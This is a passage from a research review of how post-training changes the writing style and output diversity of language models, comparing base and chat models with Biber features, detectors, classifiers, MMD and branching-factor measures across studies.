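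Chat models and the other models also received different prompts, which could have separated them in the trees. The two Cohere sources give a rough idea of the effect, because only the prompt and the interface differed. They stayed close together on the Biber features, but detectors were more sensitive to the difference. GPTZero, a commercial detector set to flag 5% of human texts by mistake, flagged 43.9% of the texts that RAID labels Cohere and 74.6% of those it labels Cohere-Chat. The gap was about twice as large for the two true pairs of base and chat models, at 28.9% versus 95.6% for Mistral and 24.8% versus 85.9% for MPT. The prompt can evidently change a model's text a good deal, but post-training probably accounts for much of the difference between base and chat models.

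Individual features are better evidence for a shared chat style than the named groups are. Rallapalli and colleagues found that many features deviate from human rates in the same direction across models, and that chat models overuse the features of dense, noun-heavy prose more strongly than base models do. Post-training doesn't explain all of this, because all 11 models, including the base models, overused relative clauses like "the dog that bit me". In HAP-E, however, the Llama base models used this construction at only about two thirds of the human rate, so whether base models overuse it depends on the model or the task.

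### Sampling settings and the base-model group

Rallapalli and colleagues also plotted each sampling setting separately within each genre. Points from the same model usually lay together, so the choice of model affected style more than the choice of setting. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* when they trained a neural network to recognize which of two sampling methods had produced a text by the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The network was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

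GPT-2, MPT and Mistral were exceptions, with scattered points. Without a repetition penalty, greedy texts from all three lay near one another, as did randomly sampled texts. This is likely because base models tend to produce repetitive text, especially under greedy decoding. Dugan and colleagues measured repetitiveness with self-BLEU, a score that rises as word sequences recur. Human texts scored 7.6, while GPT-2 scored 23.9, MPT 22.1 and Mistral 19.1. The chat versions of MPT and Mistral scored only 5.4 and 9.2. The grouping of the three base models may therefore partly reflect repetition rather than a shared natural style that chat models have lost.

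Human text tended to lie in the center of these plots, with the models around it. This could happen if base models were on one side and chat models on the other, as expected if chat models share a style, or if each model differed from human text in its own direction.

### How chat models can be both similar and recognizable

Post-training does not make all models write the same way, since their texts are easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 texts from each of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The network identified the source of new texts 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the base versions of the same four models, accuracy was 87.3%.

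The network told chat models apart more accurately than base models, but this is weak evidence that post-training makes models more distinct in general, because most of the difference seems to come from one pair. When the network only had to tell Llama from Qwen, it scored 97.8% on the chat versions and 81.7% on the base versions. On each of the other five pairs, it scored at least 95.7% on the base versions and less than two points more on the chat versions.

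The chat and base models were also tested under different conditions. The chat models answered prompts from a collection of dialogues, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The base models continued passages from the web, using random sampling and a mild repetition penalty. Either the prompts or the decoding could have made the chat models easier to recognize. The experiment does show that these four chat models were highly recognizable, regardless of how recognizable their base versions were.

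Formatting explains part of the network's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only elements such as headings, bold text and bullet points, the network still identified 77.7% of the chat texts and 38.5% of the base texts, which rarely have formatting. When they instead removed all punctuation and formatting, accuracy was still 93.8% for the chat models and 75.4% for the base models. Shuffling the words as well, which destroys the grammar, lowered it only to 88.9% and 68.3%.

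Each chat model evidently has favorite words. Llama often introduced examples with "including" or "such as", and Gemma used phrases like "let me" and "know if". Among the larger commercial models, ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude referred back to the prompt with "according to" and "based on". Biber features capture little of these preferences. Two chat models could use nominalizations and participial clauses at identical rates, and so occupy the same point in the trees, but still be distinguishable by their vocabulary and formatting.

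Two models can also be close together yet easy to tell apart on the same measure, because recognizing a source depends on how much each model's texts vary as well as on the distance between the models' averages. Suppose the averages of two base models are 4 units apart on some scale, and each model's texts have a standard deviation of 4. The averages of two chat models are only 2 units apart, but each model's texts have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the texts follow a bell curve, a program that assigns each text to the nearer average will be right about 69% of the time for the base models and 98% for the chat models, whose texts hardly overlap. If both chat models were 20 units from human text, a clustering program would still put them in one group.

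Sun and colleagues did not measure spread, so this is only a possible explanation of their result, but it shows that recognition rates can be high even when sources strongly resemble one another. They also compared pairs of answers to the same prompt by how many words the answers shared. The average score was 0.50 for answers from two different commercial chat models and 0.66 for two answers from the same model. The comparison included no human answers, so it is unclear whether the chat models resembled one another more than two people would.

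More recent models are recognizable too. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models of different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. A simple classifier identified the right model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Using only measures of vocabulary and grammar, such as sequences of parts of speech, it was right 60.7% of the time. The full classifier was still right 55.9% of the time after another model had paraphrased every answer and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

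In one experiment, Modarres and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding that mainly represents its meaning. From these embeddings, the classifier correctly identified which model wrote 66.0% of the answers. They then averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted this average from each one, which raised accuracy to 83.8%. The models' answers evidently had much in common, and this had obscured their differences. What they had in common includes the topic of the prompt as well as any shared style, so the gain in accuracy does not measure how similar the models' styles are.

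Some chat models write more alike than others. Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognize texts by five models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4, and then gave it texts by Grok, which it had never seen. It labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. The network had to choose one of the five, so ChatGPT's texts may have been the closest match even if they weren't very similar to Grok's. Still, if Grok had been equally far from all five, the labels would probably have been spread more evenly. The network also labeled most texts by Claude and Gemini as ChatGPT's when the researchers left those models out of its training.

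Shared training data can produce such resemblances. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. A neural network then told the two models apart with only 59.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% before and 50% for guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama's chat version and the other on answers from Gemma's. The network told these copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

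## Distance from human style and range of style

A tree of sources shows which ones are nearest to one another, but judging whether any of them is far from human writing also requires knowing how much human writing itself varies. Milička and colleagues estimated this variation from the same human texts that they asked models to continue. Their English collection has 500 excerpts of contemporary British writing, each about 2,000 words long. They gave the models the first 500 words of each excerpt and used the remaining 1,500 or so as the human counterpart to the models' continuations. They also compared the two parts of each excerpt to measure how much style changes within a single human text.

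### A benchmark based on two parts of one text

Milička and colleagues scored every text on Biber's six dimensions. A dimension score adds up the features at one end of a dimension and subtracts those at the other, so a single number can express how involved a text is. For each dimension, the benchmark divides the average gap between the human and model continuations by a standard error:

*b* = average of (*h* − *m*) / standard error of (*h* − *p*)

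Here *h* is the score of the human continuation, *m* is the score of the model's continuation, and *p* is the score of the 500 words that both continue. The standard error is how much an average over all the texts typically varies by chance, roughly the standard deviation of the differences divided by √500 (about 22.4). A model's overall score is the length of the vector of its six *b* values, √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *b*₆²).

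Suppose the human continuations average 2 on the first dimension, where higher means more involved, the model's continuations average −3, and the standard error is 0.5. Then *b* is (2 − (−3)) / 0.5 = 10. If *b* is 24 on the third dimension and 0 on the other four, the overall score is √(10² + 24²) = 26.

With 500 texts, a standard error of 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, so the average gap of 5 points behind a *b* of 10 is less than half the typical difference between two parts of one human text. The *b* is still high because the human differences go in both directions and mostly cancel in the average, while the model's gap persists. The score also depends on the size of the collection, because four times as many texts would halve the standard error and double every *b*. The benchmark can rank models that continued the same texts, but its scores have little meaning outside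 that collection.

### Shifts in English

The 16 models generally moved texts in similar directions. Besides the shift toward informational writing, the most consistent change was on the third dimension, from situation-dependent to explicit reference. Situation-dependent texts use many adverbs of time and place, such as "now" and "here". Explicit texts have more relative clauses ("the room in which they met"), nominalizations and phrasal coordination. The direction described in the benchmark paper fits the HAP-E results, where all four chat models overused nominalizations and phrasal coordination. However, the paper lists the two ends of this scale in the opposite order from Biber, so its plus and minus signs are easy to misread.

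Most models also became less abstract on the fifth dimension, which depends largely on passives. This is consistent with GPT-4o's low rate of agentless passives. Narrative style, the second dimension, changed little.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. The old base model davinci-002 did very well on the third dimension, where most models failed, though it shifted significantly on the first, second and fourth. Milička and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because OpenAI had not tuned it and because its training data predates the spread of model-written text. The age of the data can't matter much for overall closeness to human style, since Llama's data runs to December 2023 and Llama still came first.

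In one excerpt from a memoir, the writer reflects on the word "hope". The Llama base model continued in the same conversational style. GPT-4.5 wrote that hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

The chat version of Llama 3.1 405B broke down on a number of texts, which all scored near −30 on the first dimension. Its average shift therefore reflects both these breakdowns and a general change of style.

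Scores for individual texts also suggest that the effect of tuning depends on genre. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo both as a chat model and in a version that continues text. Fiction differed most between the two versions on the first two dimensions, while press and academic texts scored about the same. The benchmark paper presents this as a comparison of a base model with its tuned version. However, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), which describes the texts, states that the completion version was also instruction-tuned. The comparison may therefore understate what tuning does to fiction, and it can't show whether tuning a true base model would leave the other genres largely unchanged.

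### Companies, prompts and temperature

Milička and colleagues also grouped the models into a tree by their shifts on the six dimensions. The models mostly don't cluster by company, as they would if each company had a house style. All the Claude models are in one main branch, mixed with GPT and Gemini models. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are neighbors at one sampling setting but in different main branches at another.

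This mixing is consistent with a shared chat style. Models from different companies would mix this way if they had much in common and differed only in small, unsystematic ways. Milička and colleagues conclude that most models share certain tendencies but that there is no single "AI language".

Some habits that chat models share are easier to see in their wording than in dimension scores. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the English model texts and never in the human collection. Chat models from several companies use it, while base models rarely or never do.

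The sampling setting is temperature, where 0 means greedy decoding and 1 means sampling from the model's own probabilities. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature, because the same model usually gave similar results at 0 and 1. But GPT-3.5 in completion mode scored very well at temperature 1 and second to last at temperature 0. Completion models tend to get stuck repeating themselves at 0, and the English collection includes davinci-002 and the Llama base model only at temperature 1, so their good results might not hold at lower temperatures.

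The prompt had a clearer effect. In one test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers replaced the usual short instruction with a reconstruction of the long hidden prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, followed by a brief request to continue the text. The model's style changed a great deal, and by similar amounts in all genres. Its texts then resembled those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o more than its own texts under the short prompt. It also refused to continue 7% of the texts, compared with none under the short prompt at the same temperature.

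GPT-3.5 was the same model in both runs, so a model's place in the tree depends partly on its instructions. The newer models may adopt an assistant's manner by default, while GPT-3.5 did so only when the prompt described it. The experiment cannot confirm this because the researchers tried the long prompt on only one model.

### Larger shifts in Czech

The Czech version of the benchmark uses 676 human texts and eight dimensions that linguists derived from Czech writing. Claude 3 Opus did best, but its overall score, close to 40, was only slightly lower than those of the worst models in English. Some models, including one setting of Gemini 2.0 Flash, shifted significantly on all eight dimensions, whereas no model shifted significantly on all six dimensions in English.

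The best Czech score is about as bad as the worst English one, and the way the scores are calculated explains only a small part of this. The Czech collection is larger, which makes its standard error smaller, and its scores add up eight values of *b* instead of six. Together, these differences would raise the Czech scores by only about a third if the underlying gaps were equally large.

Weak command of Czech is a better explanation. In the human texts, the most common four-word sequence occurs about 15 times per million. Gemini 2.0 Flash used "a to je to" ("and that is the") 1,921 times per million because it fell into loops. A model stuck in a loop and a fluent model that overuses nominalizations are both far from human style, but for different reasons.

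No base model was good enough at Czech for a fair comparison. At temperature 1, davinci-002 produced something like nonsense poetry, and neither version of Llama wrote usable continuations. The only substitute was GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which isn't a true base model. This benchmark's evidence that base models are closer to human style therefore comes only from English.

### Comparing whole distributions

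The benchmark's scores depend on averages, in which opposite deviations can cancel out. For fiction, Li and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that avoids this problem by comparing individual texts with one another.

It begins with a kernel, a function that turns the distance *d* between two texts into a similarity. A common choice is exp(−*d*² / 2*w*²), which is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width *w* controls how quickly it falls. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the squared discrepancy in a form that amounts to this:

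MMD² = average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two model texts − 2 × average similarity of a human text and a model text

If people and the model write alike, all three averages are the same and the result is zero. If the texts from each source resemble one another more than they resemble texts from the other source, the result is well above zero.

The invented base model from the start of this report is a good test because its average rate of nominalizations equals the human average. The human texts have z-scores of −1 and 1, and the model's have −2 and 2. With a width of 2, texts that are 1, 2, 3 and 4 apart have similarities of 0.88, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.14. Counting each text's similarity to itself as 1, the average similarity is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.80 among the human texts and (1 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57 among the model's. Human and model texts are either 1 or 3 apart, so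 their average similarity to each other is (0.88 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.60. MMD² is about 0.16, although a comparison of averages would give zero.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that with kernels of this kind, MMD is a true distance between distributions, so it is zero only when the distributions are identical. It therefore covers every kind of difference, including how features combine within a text, but a single MMD value does not show which kind is present. A model could have a high MMD because its average is far from the human one, because its texts vary too little, or both.

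The numbers also depend on the features and on the width, which researchers usually set to the median distance between texts, so values from different studies are not comparable. For example, the 0.25 that Li and colleagues report for a base model's fiction cannot be compared with results based on Biber features.

### Seven chat models in five registers

Nieth and colleagues applied MMD to all 67 Biber features. They tested Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For each register, they compared 600 human texts with texts that a model wrote from descriptions of the same situations, and cut all texts to about 400 words. They also trained a logistic regression classifier to tell human from model text, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

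| Register | Human texts | What the models received | Closest to human text | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of British speech | Details of the speakers and situation | Qwen | 98.8% |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract | Apertus | 95.1% |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus | 92.0% |
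| Stories | Posts on a Reddit writing forum | Another user's story idea | Qwen | 92.3% |
| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary | Qwen | 95.4% |

To learn how much of the distance between model and human texts could be due to chance, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and compared them. MMD² between these sets rarely exceeded about 0.0025, while every model's distance from human texts exceeded this in every register. In the conversation register, all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real speech.

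A single classifier for all five registers was right 88.1% of the time, less often than any of the classifiers for a single register. The features that mark model text must therefore differ somewhat between registers, and so must any style that chat models share.

Nieth and colleagues rewrote the conversation prompt four times, changing its order, tone and phrasing. The distances changed, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is consistent with the large effect of the ChatGPT prompt on GPT-3.5, because the rewritten prompts all made the same request, while the ChatGPT prompt gave the model a different role.

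Models from the same family were close together, whereas models from the same company were often far apart in the Milička tree. Much of this difference is probably because a family here is a narrower group than a company. The two Qwen models are different sizes from a single generation, as are the two Gemma models, so each pair shares most of its training recipe. The OpenAI models in the Milička tree range from davinci-002 to GPT-4.5. The Gemma models were far from all the other chat models, which is evidence against a single compact cluster of chat models.

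Nieth and colleagues did not test base models, because these tend not to follow instructions. They suggest that tuning makes models write less like humans, and note that Apertus, with less than half as many tuning examples as Llama 3.3, was closer to human style in every register except conversation. But the two models also differ in their pretraining data and preference tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

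They also object to tests that ask a model to continue human text. A long opening already shows the model the style of the register, so continuing it mostly tests what the model learned in pretraining. This gives an advantage to base models, which were trained to continue text. But a chat model shares its base version's pretraining, so if it continues the text less faithfully, post-training must have changed either the style it favors or its ability to maintain another writer's style.

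### How much each model's style varies

MMD does not isolate spread, so Nieth and colleagues measured spread separately by summing the variances of the 67 features. They had standardized each feature to a variance of 1 in human text, so the human total is about 67. Outside conversation, the models' totals were usually lower. In academic writing, however, the totals for Apertus and Llama 3.1 8B were within the human range, although both models' text was measurably far from human text.

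Newer models differ in their range of style too. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) mapped reviews by people and six models in two dimensions. The reviews by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Pro covered about as wide an area as the human ones, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 formed compact groups. The map uses t-SNE, which can distort the sizes of groups, so the areas are only a rough guide to spread. The models were also imitating different reviewers, which may have made their writing more varied than usual.

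Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, studied another kind of variety, the range of grammar across all of a source's writing. They compared opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. They used the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, to identify the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word.

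They measured diversity with the Shannon index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of each construction. Four equally common constructions give an index of 1.39. If one of the four makes up 85% and the others 5% each, the index falls to 0.59. The index does not measure spread between texts. If every paragraph used the same varied mixture of constructions, the index would be high but the spread would be zero.

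The older models were LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral base models from 2023. The newer ones were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o, all chat models. Human writers used the most diverse constructions, followed by the older models and then the newer ones. The older models were more diverse than people in the grammatical types of words they used, but the newer models were again less diverse than the older ones. The diversity of the newspaper's own writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

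The newer models also wrote longer and more regular sentences, averaging 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 22 for the newspaper and 18 or 19 for the older models. About a third of the newspaper's sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with a slightly higher share for the older models and only 1% to 4% for the newer ones. Gude and colleagues found fewer names and dates in the newer models' text, and very few quotations in GPT-4o's. They suspect that post-training discourages specific claims that could be false.

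That is possible, but the study cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of model age, because all the older models are base models and all the newer ones are chat models. Changes in pretraining data could also have made the newer models less diverse. The prompts differed too, since the base models continued the text while the chat models were told to write as a professional journalist and to produce one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. Those instructions alone could discourage fragments and short sentences.

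Model size does not seem to be the main cause of the change in sentence length. Both generations include a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the share of short sentences fell from 38% in the older one to 4% in the newer one. But the newer model is both a later version and a chat model, so either difference could explain the drop. Running the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and the later Mistral on the same headlines, with comparable prompts, would have shown how much of the difference comes from tuning.

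## How style changes at each stage of training

Comparing finished chat models with their base versions can show that post-training as a whole changes style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions the same openings from five kinds of human text, including news articles, fiction and college essays. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length and screened out garbled text from the base models. Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the chat models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

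These figures show that whatever commercial detectors respond to comes almost entirely from post-training, but they do not show that base models write like people. The detectors are probably trained mostly on chat-model text, since that is what people submit, and may miss other machine-written text. When Reinhart and colleagues trained random forests on base-model text, the classifiers distinguished it from human text 93% to 94% of the time.

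Anand and colleagues also searched a large collection of text from before 2023 for word sequences from the continuations. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations shared the longest sequences with the collection and the chat models' continuations shared the shortest. Some of the human texts may be in the collection, which would lengthen their matches but cannot explain the difference between the base and chat models.

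Developers of some open models publish a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Researchers can find out which stage changes a model's style by giving the same prompt to consecutive checkpoints, because any systematic difference in their writing comes from the training between them.

Comparing checkpoints cannot separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its dataset, because each stage combines the two. Each stage's effect also depends on the stages before it. If SFT has already removed 60% of a model's variety, DPO can remove at most the remaining 40%, even if it would have removed more from the base model. Most of the evidence comes from the OLMo and Tülu models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained, so it largely describes one developer's methods.

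### Four checkpoints and three kinds of fiction

In the most detailed study of style at each stage, Li and colleagues had four OLMo 32B checkpoints continue human stories. They used 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019; 230 from Tell Me a Story, a collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from set prompts in workshops; and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction without an editor. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and each checkpoint wrote five continuations from each point.

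The table gives two measures based on StyleDistance embeddings. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) measures how much the sentences in the model's continuations differ in style from those in the human ones. Spread is the variance in average style between continuations, divided by the same variance for human continuations.

| Checkpoint | MMD² from *New Yorker* | MMD² from Tell Me a Story | MMD² from StoryStar | Spread, *New Yorker* |
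|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

For *The New Yorker*, SFT raised the discrepancy by 0.16 and DPO by 0.13, while RLVR made no clear difference. The length of the opening mattered only for the base model, whose discrepancy fell from 0.30 when it received 40% of a story to 0.17 when it received 90%. The final model's discrepancy stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. The base model may have picked up more of a writer's style from a longer opening, while the final model wrote in much the same way regardless of the opening's length.

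For the other two collections, however, Li and colleagues found that post-training moved the model closer to the style of Tell Me a Story and left its distance from StoryStar about the same. So the same training can move a model away from one kind of human writing and toward another.

The final model also wrote almost the same way for all three collections. Human stories from different collections had a discrepancy of up to 0.61, compared with at most 0.01 for the model's continuations. The prompt told the model to keep the story's tone, style and narrative voice, but the model adapted little. This comparison covers only the human writers and the final model, so it doesn't show which stage removed the differences.

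### How scattered the base model is

The base model's low discrepancy from *The New Yorker* partly reflects how much its style varies. Similarity among a model's own sentences raises MMD², so a model with a more varied style gets a lower value. Suppose that human sentences have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another. For a base model with a varied style, the average might be 0.30 among its own sentences and 0.35 between its sentences and the human ones, which gives an MMD² of 0.60 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.20. For a very uniform chat model, those averages might be 0.80 and 0.45, which gives an MMD² of 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.50.

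In this invented example, the chat model's sentences are more similar to human sentences than the base model's are, but its discrepancy is higher because its sentences are so similar to one another. Li and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way, arguing that the base model writes in so many styles that its texts overlap much of the human range. The rise from 0.25 to 0.52 therefore reflects both a change in style and a decrease in variety.

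However, the sixfold spread exaggerates how scattered the base model is. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human ones, and an average over fewer sentences varies more by chance. When Li and colleagues based every average on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell to 2.5 times the human level, and the variances for SFT, DPO and RLVR fell to 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29 times that level.

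The sampling temperature may also have contributed. All four checkpoints wrote at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. Base models seem more sensitive to such settings than chat models. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) tested Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions with a restrictive sampling setting and a freer one. The freer setting lowered the base model's accuracy by 19% and the chat version's by only 3%.

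Li and colleagues repeated the test with base and chat versions of three other models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For *The New Yorker*, the variance of these three base models was only 0.39 to 0.47 times the human level. The wide spread found for the OLMo base model in one setting is therefore not a general property of base models.

Post-training did not always reduce variance in these families either. Gemma's variance fell sharply for all three collections, from 0.47 to 0.09 for *The New Yorker*, but Llama's was almost unchanged for *The New Yorker* and rose for the other two. In all three families, though, the chat version was further from *The New Yorker* than the base version was, and closer to Tell Me a Story.

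### What the instruction changes

The OLMo base model received only the opening of each story, while the other checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. The base model and the SFT checkpoint therefore differ in both training and prompt. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text before the story. The table shows the resulting variance as a multiple of the human level. The researchers recalculated all the figures on matched stories, so those for *The New Yorker* differ from the earlier ones.

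| Checkpoint and prompt | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, story only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, instruction and story | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, the instruction reduced the variance from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. A base model that receives only a story may switch to another kind of text, such as a review or the next item on a web page, and the instruction may prevent this. The instruction had almost no effect on the other two collections, where the base model's variance was already fairly low.

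Compared with the base model given the instruction, SFT and DPO each reduced the variance for *The New Yorker* by 0.18. SFT had the larger effect for Tell Me a Story. For StoryStar, SFT raised the variance and DPO then cut it by more than three quarters. These results are good evidence that post-training as a whole narrowed OLMo's style, but no single stage was responsible in all three collections.

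Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves from topic to topic, using the distance in meaning between each sentence and the one before it. Human writers tend to stay on a subject for a while and then change it abruptly, so these distances vary. The distances varied less in the post-trained models' stories, and adding the instruction to the base model's prompt did little to reproduce this.

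The comparison of spread is also weak because it sets one model against many human writers, and a single novelist would probably also vary less than a magazine's contributors. Li and colleagues therefore compared the five continuations each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. The variance among these continuations, relative to the base model's, was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR. On this measure, DPO accounts for most of the narrowing, and neither the prompt nor the number of human writers can explain the drop from 0.83 to 0.37.

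### A stage can move a model toward people

The training stage that changes style the most can bring a model closer to human writing. Li and colleagues used a neural network to label the main emotion in each sentence. For *The New Yorker*, 41% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 79% in the base model's. SFT made the largest change, lowering the model's share to 37%, close to the human level. DPO then lowered it to 22%, well below the human level, and it was 21% after RLVR.

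The two groups of emotions also changed at different stages. Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust) fell from 47% to 11% at SFT, while surprise and curiosity fell mostly at DPO, from 26% to 14%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the network assigned the right group to only about two thirds of test sentences, but its errors would tend to make the sources look more alike.

An example from Tell Me a Story shows the difference in tone. A painter wakes up after a painted room has seemed to become real. The base model continued the story with "Something was terribly wrong", and the final model with "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed."

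### Variety among answers to the same prompt

Several studies measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ in content or wording. This is related to variation in style but isn't the same, because the arguments can vary when the style doesn't, or vice versa.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. Each checkpoint gave 16 answers to every prompt. The study turned the answers into embeddings that represent their meaning and calculated the average distance between them.

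OLMo 3 comes in several versions with different post-training. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero models received only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

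| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Measured from the base model, both Think and Instruct lost the most variety at SFT. But Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model, and raised variety from 38% to 62%. DPO then lowered it by 23 percentage points, the largest drop in Instruct's own training.

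Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's examples of reasoning came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This is reasonable, since the same method reduced variety in one case and raised it in the other. But Instruct's SFT may have raised variety partly because the model it started from had so little, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the new data.

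RL-Zero retained 93% of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning with automatic checks does not necessarily make answers uniform. But its effect depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct's answers, probably because the training rewarded one dominant way to solve the problems.

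Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on a test of short programs and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. They also prevented the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which made the answers less accurate but did not generally make them more varied.

Variety of meaning and variety of wording can move in opposite directions. For story prompts, the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a score for how many different word sequences the answers contained rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Researchers who counted only word sequences would conclude that post-training made the stories more varied.

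### How many next words remain plausible

Yang measured variety one token at a time with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is *e* raised to the average entropy per token, where entropy is the Shannon index of the possible tokens' probabilities. If a model gives 50% to "the", 30% to "a" and 20% to "his", the entropy is 1.03 and the branching factor is *e*^1.03 = 2.8. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39 and the branching factor is 1.5.

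Across several tasks, chat models typically had a branching factor between a fifth and a half as large as their base versions. Yang then used checkpoints to measure how much each training stage contributed to the drop on a story-writing task. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In OLMo 2 13B, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

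Yang also tested checkpoints from RLHFlow, a project that publishes methods and models for preference tuning. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from that checkpoint, DPO lowered it to 2.17, and PPO, a common RLHF algorithm that uses a separate reward model, lowered it to 2.19. The separate reward model therefore made almost no difference. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new judgments on the model's latest answers preserved more variety, perhaps because it was not limited to a fixed set of old answers.

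The branching factor does not measure style directly, since a model with few plausible next words could write in any style, including a very human one. The branching factor also tends to fall over the course of a text, in both base and chat models, so a training stage could lower the average just by making answers longer.

### Whether two models become more alike

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models come to resemble one another, which the results above do not show. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, they compared OLMo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, after each stage of training. Both models answered 263 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or gift ideas.

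Base models often fail to answer such questions directly, so Qiu and colleagues showed them three examples of a question with its answer, once with the lists and bold text in the examples and once without. A base model tends to imitate its examples, so its formatting depends on which ones the researchers choose. They therefore used the base models only for reference and based their conclusions on the changes from SFT onward.

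The average distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Their answers also came to share more words and phrases. Both models come from the same developer, so similar training data may have contributed to this.

Their form did not converge in the same way. SFT gave each model its own conventions, such as whether it used headings, opened with a phrase like "Sure!" or closed with an offer of further help. These differences were larger after RLVR, although the two models became more alike in how densely they used lists. The gap in vocabulary variety grew at DPO and then shrank at RLVR.

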